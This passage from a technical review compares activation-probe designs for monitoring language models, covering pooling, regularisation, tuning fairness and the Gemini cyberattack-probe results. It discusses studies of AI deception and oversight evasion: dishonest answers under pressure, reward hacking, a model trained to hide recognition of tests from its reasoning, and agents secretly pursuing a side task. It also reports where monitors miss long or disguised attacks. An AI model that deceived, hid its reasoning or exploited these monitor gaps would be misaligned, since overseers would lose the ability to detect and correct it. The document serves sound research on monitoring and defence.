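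Unrelated tokens are especially troublesome when harmless texts share the vocabulary of harmful ones. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, which use many of the same terms as legitimate work in biology and chemistry. They argue that rules such as softmax and the maximum let a few of these terms decide the score.

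Their alternative averages the token scores in each window of 16 neighbouring tokens, then averages the eight highest window scores. They also add a training penalty that discourages isolated peaks in harmless texts. Applying the penalty to harmful texts too made detection worse on all three models. They explain that the evidence in a harmful conversation may appear in several separate places, such as an initial request and a later follow-up.

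On the chemical test sets, He and colleagues measured AUROC with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, which emphasizes very low rates. A rule that weights windows by their scores reached 78.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, 73.5% on Qwen3-8B and 76.4% on Gemma-2-9B. Averaging the top eight windows raised these figures to 81.0%, 75.5% and 77.6%, and adding the penalty raised them to 81.7%, 76.2% and 78.1%. The gains are consistent but small, and on Llama they are no larger than the variation between training runs. Taking the single highest window of attention-weighted scores did much worse, at 68% to 72%.

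The eight windows are often not independent, because each window starts one token after the previous one and a single token usually appears in 16 of them. In the opening example, all eight of the highest windows would contain the same token, and their average would be −0.31, the same as the best window's score. Averaging within each window therefore provides most of the protection against one stray token. Averaging across the eight windows adds protection mainly when the high scores come from slightly different places.

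The choice of pooling rule mattered less on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes datasets, where the new method trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4 points. Those texts average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons conversations. Shorter texts reduce both dilution and stray peaks, but He and colleagues also point out that "high-stakes" is more loosely defined, so length may not be the only cause. Their method still raises false alarms in long professional discussions full of technical terms, where the misleading evidence is spread over many tokens and no pooling rule can remove it.

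### From a few sentences to a whole story

A concept can be easier to detect from the average over tokens in a short passage but from individual tokens in a long one. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They used pairs of training texts, each one to three sentences long, that shared the same sentence structure but differed in whether they contained the concept. For each layer, they trained one probe on the last token and another on the average over all tokens.

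For ambition in Llama-3-8B, using the average activation was more accurate than using the last token's activation at most layers. The average was already 87% accurate before the first layer, where each activation depends only on its own token. The last token was no better than guessing there, since it is often a punctuation mark. Much of the evidence in these short texts is therefore in the choice of words, and averaging captures it even before the model's layers process the text.

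The advantage of averaging shrank in deeper layers, which suggests that the model gradually gathers information about the text into the last token. Other models may not keep it there. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested whether a concept vector could tell test questions from ordinary conversations. In Nemotron3-49B, the last-token score had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers but was close to chance in all later layers. The score averaged over all tokens also separated the two classes in the middle layers. The test questions and the conversations came from different datasets, so the average may have picked up differences in style as well as signs of a test.

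The choice of layer can therefore change which pooling rule looks best. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 using an early probe design and kept it for all six rules, which may have put the last token at a disadvantage. Layer choice can't explain every poor result for the last token, though. Goldberg and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each rule, and the last token still did no better than a random one on their main text datasets.

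Abdelwahab and colleagues then applied the same probes to 50 stories per concept. Each story had three paragraphs of ten sentences, with a linking sentence between paragraphs. The concept appeared only in the two linking sentences. They scored the story after every word, using either that word's activation or the average of all activations so far.

Averaged over the 50 stories, the score from individual words rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it afterwards. The running average lost this pattern because the earlier sentences without the concept diluted the linking ones. If sentences with the concept score 1, the others score −1 and all are equally long, the running average is −0.82 after both the first and second linking sentences. A threshold suited to longer texts might pick up part of this small rise from −1, but the researchers kept the threshold the probe had learned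 from short passages.

The last token has a different problem in long texts, because its score depends on where the text stops. Chrabąszcz and colleagues plotted scores along a model's reasoning and found that the average and maximum followed stable paths, but the last-token score did not. In the stories, the last token would score low because the final paragraph doesn't contain the concept. To detect ambition anywhere in a story, a monitor would need to keep the highest score from any point in the text, and that score also rises with the number of unrelated words.

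## How the ranking depends on labelled examples and training choices

A probe learns its direction from labelled texts, and an attention probe also learns its token weights from them. When labels are scarce, a fitted direction can reflect chance patterns in the training set, and a plain difference of averages may be more reliable. The penalty, optimiser, layer and random seed can also change how the methods rank, even if the labels stay the same.

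### Many directions fit a small training set

Suppose a developer trains a probe on 20 high-stakes and 20 harmless texts, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2020) shows that if the activations in each class follow a normal distribution, and there are more dimensions than training texts by more than a couple, some direction almost certainly reproduces every training label exactly. With 40 texts and 4,096 dimensions, this would be true even if the labels were random, so a perfect training score is no evidence that the probe has found the concept.

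In two dimensions, if the positive text is at (1, 1) and the negative one is at (−1, −1), the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all separate them. But a new text at (2, −1) scores 2 with the first set of weights, −1 with the second and 1 with the third. The labels don't determine which weights are right, so the choice depends on the L2 penalty, which favours short weight vectors and here gives the direction (1, 1).

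### From fitting to averaging by raising the penalty

With a strong enough penalty, logistic regression turns into difference-in-means. To see why, let t be 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and let p be the probability that the probe assigns to the text. If the penalty applies to w but not to b, the best fit satisfies two conditions:

λw = (1/n) Σ (tᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ

Σ (tᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

As λ grows, w shrinks towards zero, so every text gets nearly the same probability. By the second condition, that probability must equal t̄, the share of positives in the training set. The first condition then becomes

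λw → (1/n) Σ (tᵢ − t̄)xᵢ = t̄(1 − t̄)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The factor t̄(1 − t̄) changes only the length of w, so w points in the difference-in-means direction even when the classes differ in size. This is no longer true if the penalty also applies to b, because every predicted probability then approaches 0.5 and the direction of w approaches t̄μ⁺ − (1 − t̄)μ⁻. With 10 positives among 1,760 texts, that direction points almost directly away from the mean activation of the harmless texts. Giving the two classes equal total weight in the loss restores the difference-in-means direction.

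The two linear families are thus the ends of one dial. In the earlier example, a tenth of the high-stakes texts had a value of 20 on an engineering feature, and difference-in-means gave that feature as much weight as the one for stakes. Solving the same example for several penalties gives:

| λ | Engineering weight ÷ stakes weight |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.95 |
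| Difference-in-means | 1 |

A harmless engineering question outscores an ordinary high-stakes text once this ratio passes 0.1, so λ = 1 is already too strong here.

Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, prove a similar result for support vector machines, linear classifiers that try to keep a wide gap between the classes. When the classes are of equal size, the direction is exactly difference-in-means once the penalty passes a finite threshold. When they are unequal, it is close. However, with unequal classes and a strong penalty, the boundary moves past the smaller class, so the classifier puts every text in the larger one even though its direction is good. Logistic regression has the same problem. With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, b approaches log(10/1,750), or −5.2, and every text gets a probability of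 about 0.6%. The probe looks useless when judged by accuracy at a 50% threshold, but its AUROC equals that of difference-in-means.

As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the probe's direction approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes (*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, 2025). In low dimensions, only a few texts determine that gap. Wang and Thrampoulidis show that with enough dimensions, and noise spread evenly over them, all the training texts are equally close to the boundary, so the direction depends on every one.

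### When averaging wins

The best penalty strength depends on the noise as well as on the number of labels. Wang and Thrampoulidis studied a classifier that minimises squared error plus an L2 penalty, with more dimensions than examples. When the noise was about equally large in every direction, a stronger penalty always helped, and simple averaging, which is the limit of a very strong penalty, was best. When one direction was much noisier than the rest, averaging was no longer best, and in some cases no penalty at all worked better. A classifier with a strong penalty can't selectively remove the noisy direction. Whitening works well on real activations, which suggests that they often have such directions.

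*Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect the ranking to change with more labelled examples. It compares logistic regression with naive Bayes, whose linear form is difference-in-means with each coordinate divided by its variance. Strongly penalised logistic regression on rescaled activations gives a similar result. In the paper's theory, the number of examples a method needs to get near its own lowest error grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions for naive Bayes, but in proportion to the number of dimensions for logistic regression. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions therefore means naive Bayes needs 8% more examples and logistic regression needs twice as many. But naive Bayes ignores correlations, so its lowest error is usually higher, and logistic regression can overtake it when there are enough examples.

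Zheng and colleagues saw this crossover on image features, but only in models trained on labelled images. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, so the crossover may not occur in them.

Henry's results suggest that logistic regression can beat difference-in-means even with fewer training examples than dimensions. He had 400 training texts per concept and 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions, so logistic regression could fit the training set perfectly. It still beat difference-in-means in 84 of 102 combinations of concept and model and tied in 17. Many of these wins were tiny differences near a perfect score, as Henry points out, but the gaps on hard concepts were real. His matched sentence pairs probably made fitting easier than ordinary texts would have.

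Strong penalties can nonetheless work well. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested a range of penalties on probes trained on 900 examples. The AUROC was stable for penalties 10 to 10,000 times as strong as scikit-learn's default, and penalties near the upper end of that range gave close to the best AUROC for every model. The default did slightly worse. With 90 examples, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 across six models, compared with 0.89 to 0.96 with all 900.

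### What a query vector adds to the problem

An attention probe fits a query vector q as well as a value vector v, so it has twice as many weights as a linear probe. A very strong penalty on both shrinks q to zero, so every token counts equally and v also approaches difference-in-means on the averaged activations. With a weak penalty, q makes overfitting easier, because the probe can favour whichever tokens happen to separate a training set of 40 texts.

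*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) analyses how training moves such a query when v is fixed. If one token has a score of s₁, all the others have a score of s and the first token's weight is a, the size of the step is proportional to

(s₁ − s) · a(1 − a)

The query q therefore barely changes once one token dominates, since a(1 − a) is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when a is 0.99. The probe can get stuck on a token it favoured because of a few unrepresentative examples. The analysis also shows that no finite q reaches the lowest possible loss. Without a penalty, q keeps growing throughout training, so how sharply the probe focuses depends on when training stops.

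### Spam and dishonesty from a handful of positives

A company that wants to detect a rare kind of misbehaviour may have three examples of it and thousands of harmless texts. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested all three families in this situation, using the cosine version of difference-in-means as the concept vector. They also tested probes on sparse autoencoder features, for a total of 13 combinations of probe and pooling rule.

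One task was to detect spam in emails with Gemma-2-9b. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that asks a question neutrally and then puts pressure on the model to answer falsely. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the cases in which the model knew the right answer. They trained each probe with either as many negatives as positives or a large fixed number, which was 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. The gains from the larger number, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC at 1 to 10 positives, were:

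| Task | Positives | Gain in AUROC | Gain in detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Dishonesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

A calculation for difference-in-means explains most of this pattern. If every coordinate has a variance of 1, the error in μ⁺ − μ⁻ has a variance of 1/n₊ + 1/n₋ per coordinate. With 5 positives, increasing the negatives from 5 to 1,750 halves this variance from 0.4 to 0.2, the same reduction as doubling both classes. More negatives would barely reduce it further, because the error in the positive average remains. If the true averages are 8 apart in 4,096 dimensions, the AUROC rises from 0.86 to 0.94. With 100 positives, the extra negatives also nearly halve the variance, but the AUROC is already above 0.99 without them.

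Adding the negatives also weakened the penalty on the linear probes, because Tyagi and Heimersheim kept scikit-learn's default λ of 1/n. The penalty fell from 0.05 with 20 texts to 0.0006 with 1,760, which may explain part of the change in score.

The probe families responded differently to extra negatives. On spam, attention probes had a lower AUROC when trained with many negatives, but with balanced training they often had a high detection rate at 1% false positives. Their rank therefore depends on the number of negatives and the measure used. The averages in the table mix families, so they don't show how many positives a linear probe needs to outperform the cosine probe. The extra negatives also didn't clearly help on text messages, a kind of spam absent from the training data. With 1 to 10 positives, AUROC rose by 0.012 but the detection rate fell by 0.031, and with 50 to 150, both fell.

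Synthetic positives produced clearer differences between the probe families. Tyagi and Heimersheim asked GPT-4o-mini to write new spam emails to add to 1 to 10 real ones. Doubling the number of positives with synthetic emails raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026 on average and the detection rate by 0.104, about as much as doubling the real examples. Across all 13 combinations, tripling worked best. At 10 or 20 times the original number, cosine probes became much worse, linear probes kept little of their gain, and sparse autoencoder probes kept improving. A class average weights every text equally, so a large number of similar texts can dominate it. If synthetic emails expand a set of 5 real ones to 100, they make up 95% of the average, and the direction partly detects GPT-4o-mini's style.

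Larger models tended to need fewer positive examples. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, size helped most when there were 1 to 10 positive examples, though some smaller models beat larger ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim probed only one layer of each model, so a poor choice of layer could explain some of these exceptions.

### From 32 labels to a million

Spam is an easy concept, and a handful of examples works much less well for harder ones. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built six datasets of text pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a true statement and the same statement with one wrong name. They trained two kinds of probe on 20 models. One was a logistic regression on the last token of one layer. The other was a sequence-aware probe called CC++, which scores every token using all layers, smooths the scores along the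 text and takes the maximum. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the logistic regression has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352.

For CC++ on true and false statements, the error, defined as 1 − AUROC, roughly follows

error = E + (0.5 − E) · B/(B + D√N)

where D is the number of labels, N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and E is the error that remains with unlimited labels. For the Qwen2.5 models, E is 0.15 · N^(−0.22) and B is 3,400. The formula gives these AUROCs:

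| Labels | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The formula's typical error is 0.03, so the second decimal is only approximate. Still, 32 labels are almost useless here, whereas on several public safety datasets a last-token probe scored nearly perfectly with that many. Wu and Wei's explanation is that in many of those datasets the label can be predicted from the words alone.

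In all five model families, the last-token probe got close to its lowest error with fewer labels than CC++ needed, but on Qwen2.5 CC++ overtook it when labels were plentiful. This is the clearest evidence that a more flexible probe needs more labels to show its advantage. CC++ could also use every layer, so the result can't be credited to token weighting alone. Wu and Wei could predict the better probe for a larger model from results on smaller ones, and when the prediction was wrong, the chosen probe's error was on average only 0.006 higher than the better probe's.

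### How unequal tuning creates a false winner

Trying more settings for one method can make it look better than another that is equally good. In their additional experiments, Tyagi and Heimersheim searched over eight penalties for linear probes, and over six learning rates and five strengths of weight decay for attention probes. The cosine probe had nothing to tune. Suppose three methods are equally good, and the AUROC of each setting varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. If researchers use the same data to choose the setting and calculate the final score, the score will be 0.041 too high on average for the best of 30 settings and 0.028 too high for the best of eight, while a single setting has no such bias.

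Separate validation data remove this bias, but they use up labels. In the tuned comparison, Tyagi and Heimersheim took the validation examples from a separate pool and didn't count them among the positives, so a tuned probe with "5 positives" needed more than five, while the cosine probe needed only five. Their main results avoid this by using fixed settings, though a fixed setting can suit one family of probes better than another. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) therefore limits its comparison of linear and cosine-based classifiers to the one penalty it used. If one study's activations are ten times as large as another's, the same λ is in effect a hundred times weaker in the first study. In RAPTOR's tests, choosing λ well accounted for most of logistic regression's lead over difference-in-means.

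The optimiser can affect a probe in much the same way as a penalty on its weights. If the weights start at zero and the classes are equal in size, the first step of ordinary gradient descent points along difference-in-means. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) shows that longer training leads towards the same direction as ever weaker penalties, so stopping early keeps a probe closer to difference-in-means. AdamW starts in a different direction because it divides each coordinate's step by the size of that coordinate's gradient. If the class averages differ by (3, 0.1), gradient descent first moves along (3, 0.1) and AdamW along roughly (1, 1). With thousands of weak, noisy coordinates, this could be a serious handicap in a short run, and it may be one reason why EleutherAI's mean-pooled probes did better with LBFGS.

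Choosing the layer where one method performs best favours that method. On the 9B model in AxBench, difference-in-means and the linear probe each beat the other at its own best layer, so using either method to choose the layer would have made that method win. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used logistic regression to choose the five best layers before comparing it with difference-in-means and linear discriminant analysis. Using five layers instead of one reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

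A single training run can also give a misleading result. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), which probed models for syntax, reports accuracies of 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 on one Gemma-4 model with three random seeds. All three are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of only 48 items, so the largest gap would be seven items. Seeds matter most for attention probes. Bajwa and Poesio averaged the scores of three attention probes trained from different seeds, which reduces the noise but also makes their attention probe a small ensemble. Their logistic regression used a penalty copied from an earlier study of deception in a different model.

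A fair comparison would use the same training texts, test texts and rescaling for every method, and the same pooling rule if the question is about directions. Researchers would choose each method's layer and settings using the same validation labels and a similar number of attempts, and would count those labels towards the method's total number of labelled examples. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) has a useful way to handle seeds. It picks settings by their average accuracy on two seeds, scores them on the third, and repeats this until each seed has been used for testing.

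The search over penalties for logistic regression should also include very strong ones, so that difference-in-means is in effect one of the options. Logistic regression could then have a lower AUROC than difference-in-means only if the validation data led to the wrong choice of penalty. That could easily happen with five positives. If a developer holds out two of them and the true AUROC is 0.9, the estimated AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1, however many negatives there are. Difference-in-means needs no penalty, so it can use all five positives to compute the direction.

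## Whether the ranking survives longer texts, new topics and different prompts

Even in a fair comparison, the probe that performs best on texts like the training data may be the wrong one for a product, because users send longer texts, on other subjects and in other formats. Kramár and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that no family of probes performs best in every setting. They trained probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly on short prompts, then measured nine kinds of error, many of them on texts unlike any in the training set.

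### Nine kinds of error on Gemini

The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Of the nine errors, four are false alarms and five are missed attacks. The long prompts consist mostly of code, and the ordinary ones average more than 900,000 tokens.

For each design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes from different random starting values and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on validation texts. They chose its threshold the same way. The validation texts covered only two of the nine errors, false alarms on ordinary short prompts and missed short attacks, so long prompts and conversations did not affect either choice.

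The table gives error rates in percent for four probes. The moving-average and rolling attention probes are the EMA and ten-token-window designs introduced earlier.

| Error | Mean linear | Moving-average linear | Attention | Rolling attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 13.55 | 0.0 | 1.23 |
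| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.41 | 16.78 | 10.07 | 6.71 |
| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 8.20 | 75.41 | 3.28 | 11.48 |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69 | 11.37 | 9.98 | 8.58 |
| Missed long attacks | 99.13 | 1.73 | 87.88 | 3.03 |
| Missed attacks in conversations | 63.32 | 5.41 | 35.91 | 26.25 |
| Missed disguised attacks, first set | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.40 | 2.41 |
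| Missed disguised attacks, second set | 47.56 | 14.15 | 43.39 | 42.46 |
| Overall weighted error | 6.18 | 8.63 | 3.53 | 2.64 |

The attention probe beats the mean linear probe on all nine errors. Rolling attention beats plain attention on only five errors, but its overall error is lower because it misses far fewer long attacks. The moving-average probe beats the mean probe on six errors, but its overall error is higher, mainly because it flags 13.55% of ordinary long prompts.

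Kramár and colleagues conclude that no single method is best under every distribution shift. Their MultiMax probe with 20 heads, for example, caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

### How the weights affect the order

The overall error is the weighted average described earlier, with stated weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security texts. False alarms on ordinary prompts get the largest weight because, if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a false positive rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms for every attack.

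The stated weights don't reproduce the published overall errors: they would give the attention probe 7.3% instead of 3.53%. A weight of 2 for missed attacks reproduces the overall errors of all four probes to within rounding, so the published figures were probably calculated with that weight.

The difference changes the order of the two linear probes:

| Weight of a missed attack | Mean linear | Moving-average linear | Attention | Rolling attention |
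|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

The two linear probes tie when the weight is about 3.1, so which is better depends on how many missed attacks a company would accept to avoid one false alarm. This calculation keeps the published thresholds, but new weights would normally lead to new thresholds.

Rolling attention beats plain attention with either weight, but its lead comes entirely from the long attacks. Without the long-attack row, and with a weight of 2 for missed attacks, plain attention would win by 2.0% to 2.6%. A service that limits prompts to a few thousand tokens would have little reason to prefer the rolling version.

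### What a single threshold can hide

Suppose a company tests two copies of the same probe and gives one a lower threshold. That copy misses fewer attacks and raises more false alarms, so it wins on all five kinds of missed attack and loses on all four kinds of false alarm. Counting wins would make it seem that each copy has its own strengths, even though both rank every text identically.

Rolling attention and plain attention also split the nine errors five to four, and the pattern is similar, with rolling attention flagging more inputs of nearly every kind, harmful or harmless. The exceptions are harmless security questions, where it raises fewer false alarms, and the first set of disguised attacks, where the two probes differ by 0.01 points. Much of the apparent reversal could therefore come from the thresholds.

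The most reliable comparison in the table is between the attention probe and the mean probe. The attention probe has fewer false alarms and fewer misses on short prompts, long prompts and conversations. A difference in thresholds can't explain this, because raising the mean probe's threshold until its false alarms matched the attention probe's would only make it miss more attacks.

The results on long prompts are harder to interpret. Plain attention caught 12% of the long attacks without flagging any of the 812 ordinary long prompts. Its threshold was clearly too high for texts of that length, and a lower one would have caught more attacks, but these figures don't show how many more or how many false alarms it would have raised. Attention weights do become diluted in long texts, so the threshold probably explains only part of the gap. An AUROC for the long prompts alone would show how much.

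The mean probe flagged 0.87% of long attacks and 0.5% of ordinary long prompts, so at its threshold it hardly separated the two. In principle, a company could set a different threshold for each range of prompt lengths. It would need labelled long prompts to do this, but it would only have to score them once, which takes much less compute than training on them.

Some of the test sets are also small. The false alarm rates on harmless conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a set of 61 conversations. Rates of 3.28% and 11.48% would then mean two and seven false alarms, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

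### What else differs between the Gemini probes

The attention probes differ from the linear ones both in how they weight tokens and in having a small neural network. The main table has no probe that combines this network with mean pooling, so it can't show how much of the drop from 6.18% to 3.53% comes from the token weighting.

The training setup may also have lowered the linear probes' scores. Kramár and colleagues ran a second comparison on public datasets with Gemma-2-9B, using training and test texts from the same source. Their mean-pooled linear probe scored much lower than logistic regression had in earlier work. They blame their training setup, which they had tuned for much larger probes. If they used the same setup on Gemini, the linear probes in the main table could probably have done better.

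The dataset scores suggest another cause. The table shows AUROCs for five of the datasets. Each is the median over 100 training runs, except for the logistic regression scores, which come from the earlier work.

| Dataset | Mean linear | Logistic regression | Attention | Rolling attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology news | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Entertainment news | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
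| Justice | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Commonsense morality | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The mean-pooled probe did slightly better than logistic regression on news topics, where many words indicate the topic, and far worse on moral judgements. A bad training setup alone would not obviously produce this pattern. The earlier work mainly used last-token probes, so pooling may explain part of the gap. A judgement about a whole scenario is more likely to be present in the last token's activation than in the average across all tokens.

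The attention probe matched or beat logistic regression on all nine public datasets with published scores, but its lead was 0.02 or less on five of them. Its largest lead, 0.11, was on commonsense morality. Kramár and colleagues note that earlier work reached only 0.86 on that dataset, and suggest that the neural network they added explains their higher score. If they are right, the network accounts for more of the lead over logistic regression than the token weighting does.

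Rolling attention never beat plain attention on these nine datasets, so the ranking of the two designs changed when the test texts weren't much longer than the training texts. These scores are AUROCs, so thresholds can't explain the result on these datasets. But most of the gaps are 0.01 or less, so they are little help in choosing a design for short texts.

Adding long prompts to the training data can also remove the problem, without changing the plain attention probe's design. A probe that Kramár and colleagues trained this way missed only 1.34% of long attacks, and its overall error was 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for rolling attention. Training it cost 22 times as much because the activations of long prompts don't fit in the training hardware's memory.

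### How much the choice among 100 seeds matters

Training each design with many seeds and keeping the seed that did best on validation texts helped some designs more than others. The table compares the test error, in percent, of a typical seed, the chosen seed and the seed that did best on the test texts.

| Probe | Typical seed | Chosen seed | Best seed on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
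| Attention | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Rolling attention | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The starting values hardly affect the mean linear probe. However, at least one of the 100 plain attention probes had a lower test error than any of the rolling attention probes. The validation texts were too short to show which probes would work well on long prompts, so nobody could have picked that probe in advance. Including a few long prompts in the validation set might have changed which probe ranked first.

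Kramár and colleagues also tested whether the ranking could be due to lucky seeds. They repeatedly drew new sets of 100 seeds from their results and chose the seed that did best on validation each time. Rolling attention beat plain attention in more than 99.6% of the draws and the mean linear probe in all of them. It beat the best design AlphaEvolve found in only 51%, so those two are tied. Every draw used the same test prompts, so these percentages don't show whether the ranking would hold on another set of long attacks.

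### Truth probes on 18 datasets

Kramár and colleagues did not test concept vectors. The online report *How well do truth probes generalise?* partly fills this gap for short texts. It compares eight linear methods on Llama-2-13B-chat, including difference-in-means, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (the whitened version of difference-in-means). All eight read the last token, and none is sequence-aware.

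The 18 datasets range from statements about cities to product reviews, news topics and science questions. Each probe learned from 400 questions in one dataset and then had to pick out correct answers in the others. With ten layers, this made about 1,500 probes and 25,000 tests. The main measure is recovered accuracy:

recovered accuracy = accuracy on the new dataset / accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset

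If a transferred probe is 72% accurate and the best probe trained on the new dataset is 90% accurate, the transferred probe recovers 80% of the best probe's accuracy. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. This measure overstates how well weak probes do on hard datasets. If the best probe is only 62.5% accurate on a two-way choice, random guessing, which is 50% accurate, also recovers 80%.

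The probe that transferred best was a difference-in-means vector trained on encyclopedia topics, which recovered 92.8% on average. Other methods did nearly as well with the same layer and training set, and most methods' average scores were close, so this result doesn't make difference-in-means the best method.

Linear discriminant analysis was the exception. With the same pooling, it was more accurate than difference-in-means on new questions from the training dataset but less accurate on other datasets. This fits the earlier point that whitening can fail when correlations change. Testing the two methods only on new questions from the training dataset would therefore have favored the one that transfers worse.

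### Streaming probes for biology, chemistry and general high stakes

He and colleagues studied streaming probes, which score a conversation while the model writes it. They trained separate probes for biological weapons, chemical weapons and general high-stakes conversations, so their results show whether a ranking holds across topics, but not whether a probe trained on one topic works on another.

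On biology, averaging the eight highest-scoring windows beat all five competing probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It raised the AUROC from a baseline of 97.4% to about 98.2%, removing 31% of the remaining error. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected about a third more harmful conversations. It also led on chemistry, but not on the general high-stakes texts, as the earlier comparison of pooling rules showed.

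The best activations to read also varied with the topic. Most probes read the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. He and colleagues got better results from what the layers add to it, using the output of the attention step for biology and high stakes and the output of the feed-forward step for chemistry. The pooling rules could therefore rank differently in a study that used only the residual stream, because some rules may gain more than others from a cleaner signal. All the probes in this comparison have fitted weights, so it doesn't show how difference-in-means would have done.

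### Concept vectors for reward hacking and for recognising a test

A concept vector built from artificial examples can carry over to very different texts. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire used simple synthetic code examples to build a difference-in-means direction for reward hacking (finding a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task). Among ordinary web texts, the direction responded most strongly to passages such as one about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. These passages share a theme with the training examples but hardly any vocabulary.

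Goodfire also reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the reasoning. This is encouraging for activation probes in general, but ranking the families would require testing a fitted direction and a concept vector on the same runs.

Transfer failed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether a model detects that it is being tested. Prompts are hard to label for this because a model may detect a test without mentioning it. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and to leave any mention of testing out of its reasoning. They then built probes on the original model, which had not been trained to use the sign, and used them to predict when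 the fine-tuned model would write it.

Four of the ten probes were concept vectors made from contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Just before the model began to reason, their median AUROCs over four test sets ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, close to guessing. Vectors made from prompts that tell the model whether it is being tested evidently don't detect when a model works this out from clues.

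Donnelly and colleagues trained the other six probes on sentences in which the original model said it suspected a test. For each of three labels, they computed a difference-in-means direction and fitted a linear classifier. The table gives the median AUROCs at the same position.

| What the model had said | Training sentences | Difference-in-means | Fitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user intends to evaluate it | 156 | 0.519 | 0.542 |
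| The question looks like a test question | 1,450 | 0.642 | 0.477 |
| Either | 1,606 | 0.661 | 0.635 |

Difference-in-means leads on two labels and the fitted classifier on one, but the scores are too low to support this apparent reversal. Donnelly and colleagues scored 12 unrelated directions with the same choice of layers, and the 95th percentile of those scores was 0.692. None of the probes reached that level, so their order could be noise.

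A high score on a single test set can be misleading. A concept vector built from 16 prompt pairs reached an AUROC of 0.931 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, but only 0.477 on real conversations. Each reasoning prompt began with one of two words, and that word alone predicted the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so the vector was probably detecting the prompt format.

The same vector did change the model's answers when Donnelly and colleagues used it for steering. On real conversations, the section sign appeared in 14.8% of answers without steering. Pushing the activations towards "evaluation" raised this to 37.5%, and pushing them towards "deployment" lowered it to 0.9%. A vector can therefore be connected to a concept even if it fails to detect that concept in new texts.

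The probes in this study may have failed for any of several reasons. Unlike training, testing used a fine-tuned model, a different point in the text and unstated rather than stated suspicion. The section sign is also an imperfect label, since it followed cues that a question came from a test but not cues about the user's intent.

### Adding a question before the probe reads the text

A developer can also change the prompt to make a concept easier to detect. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 150,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model had said something it knew to be false. They then tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly working on a second task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

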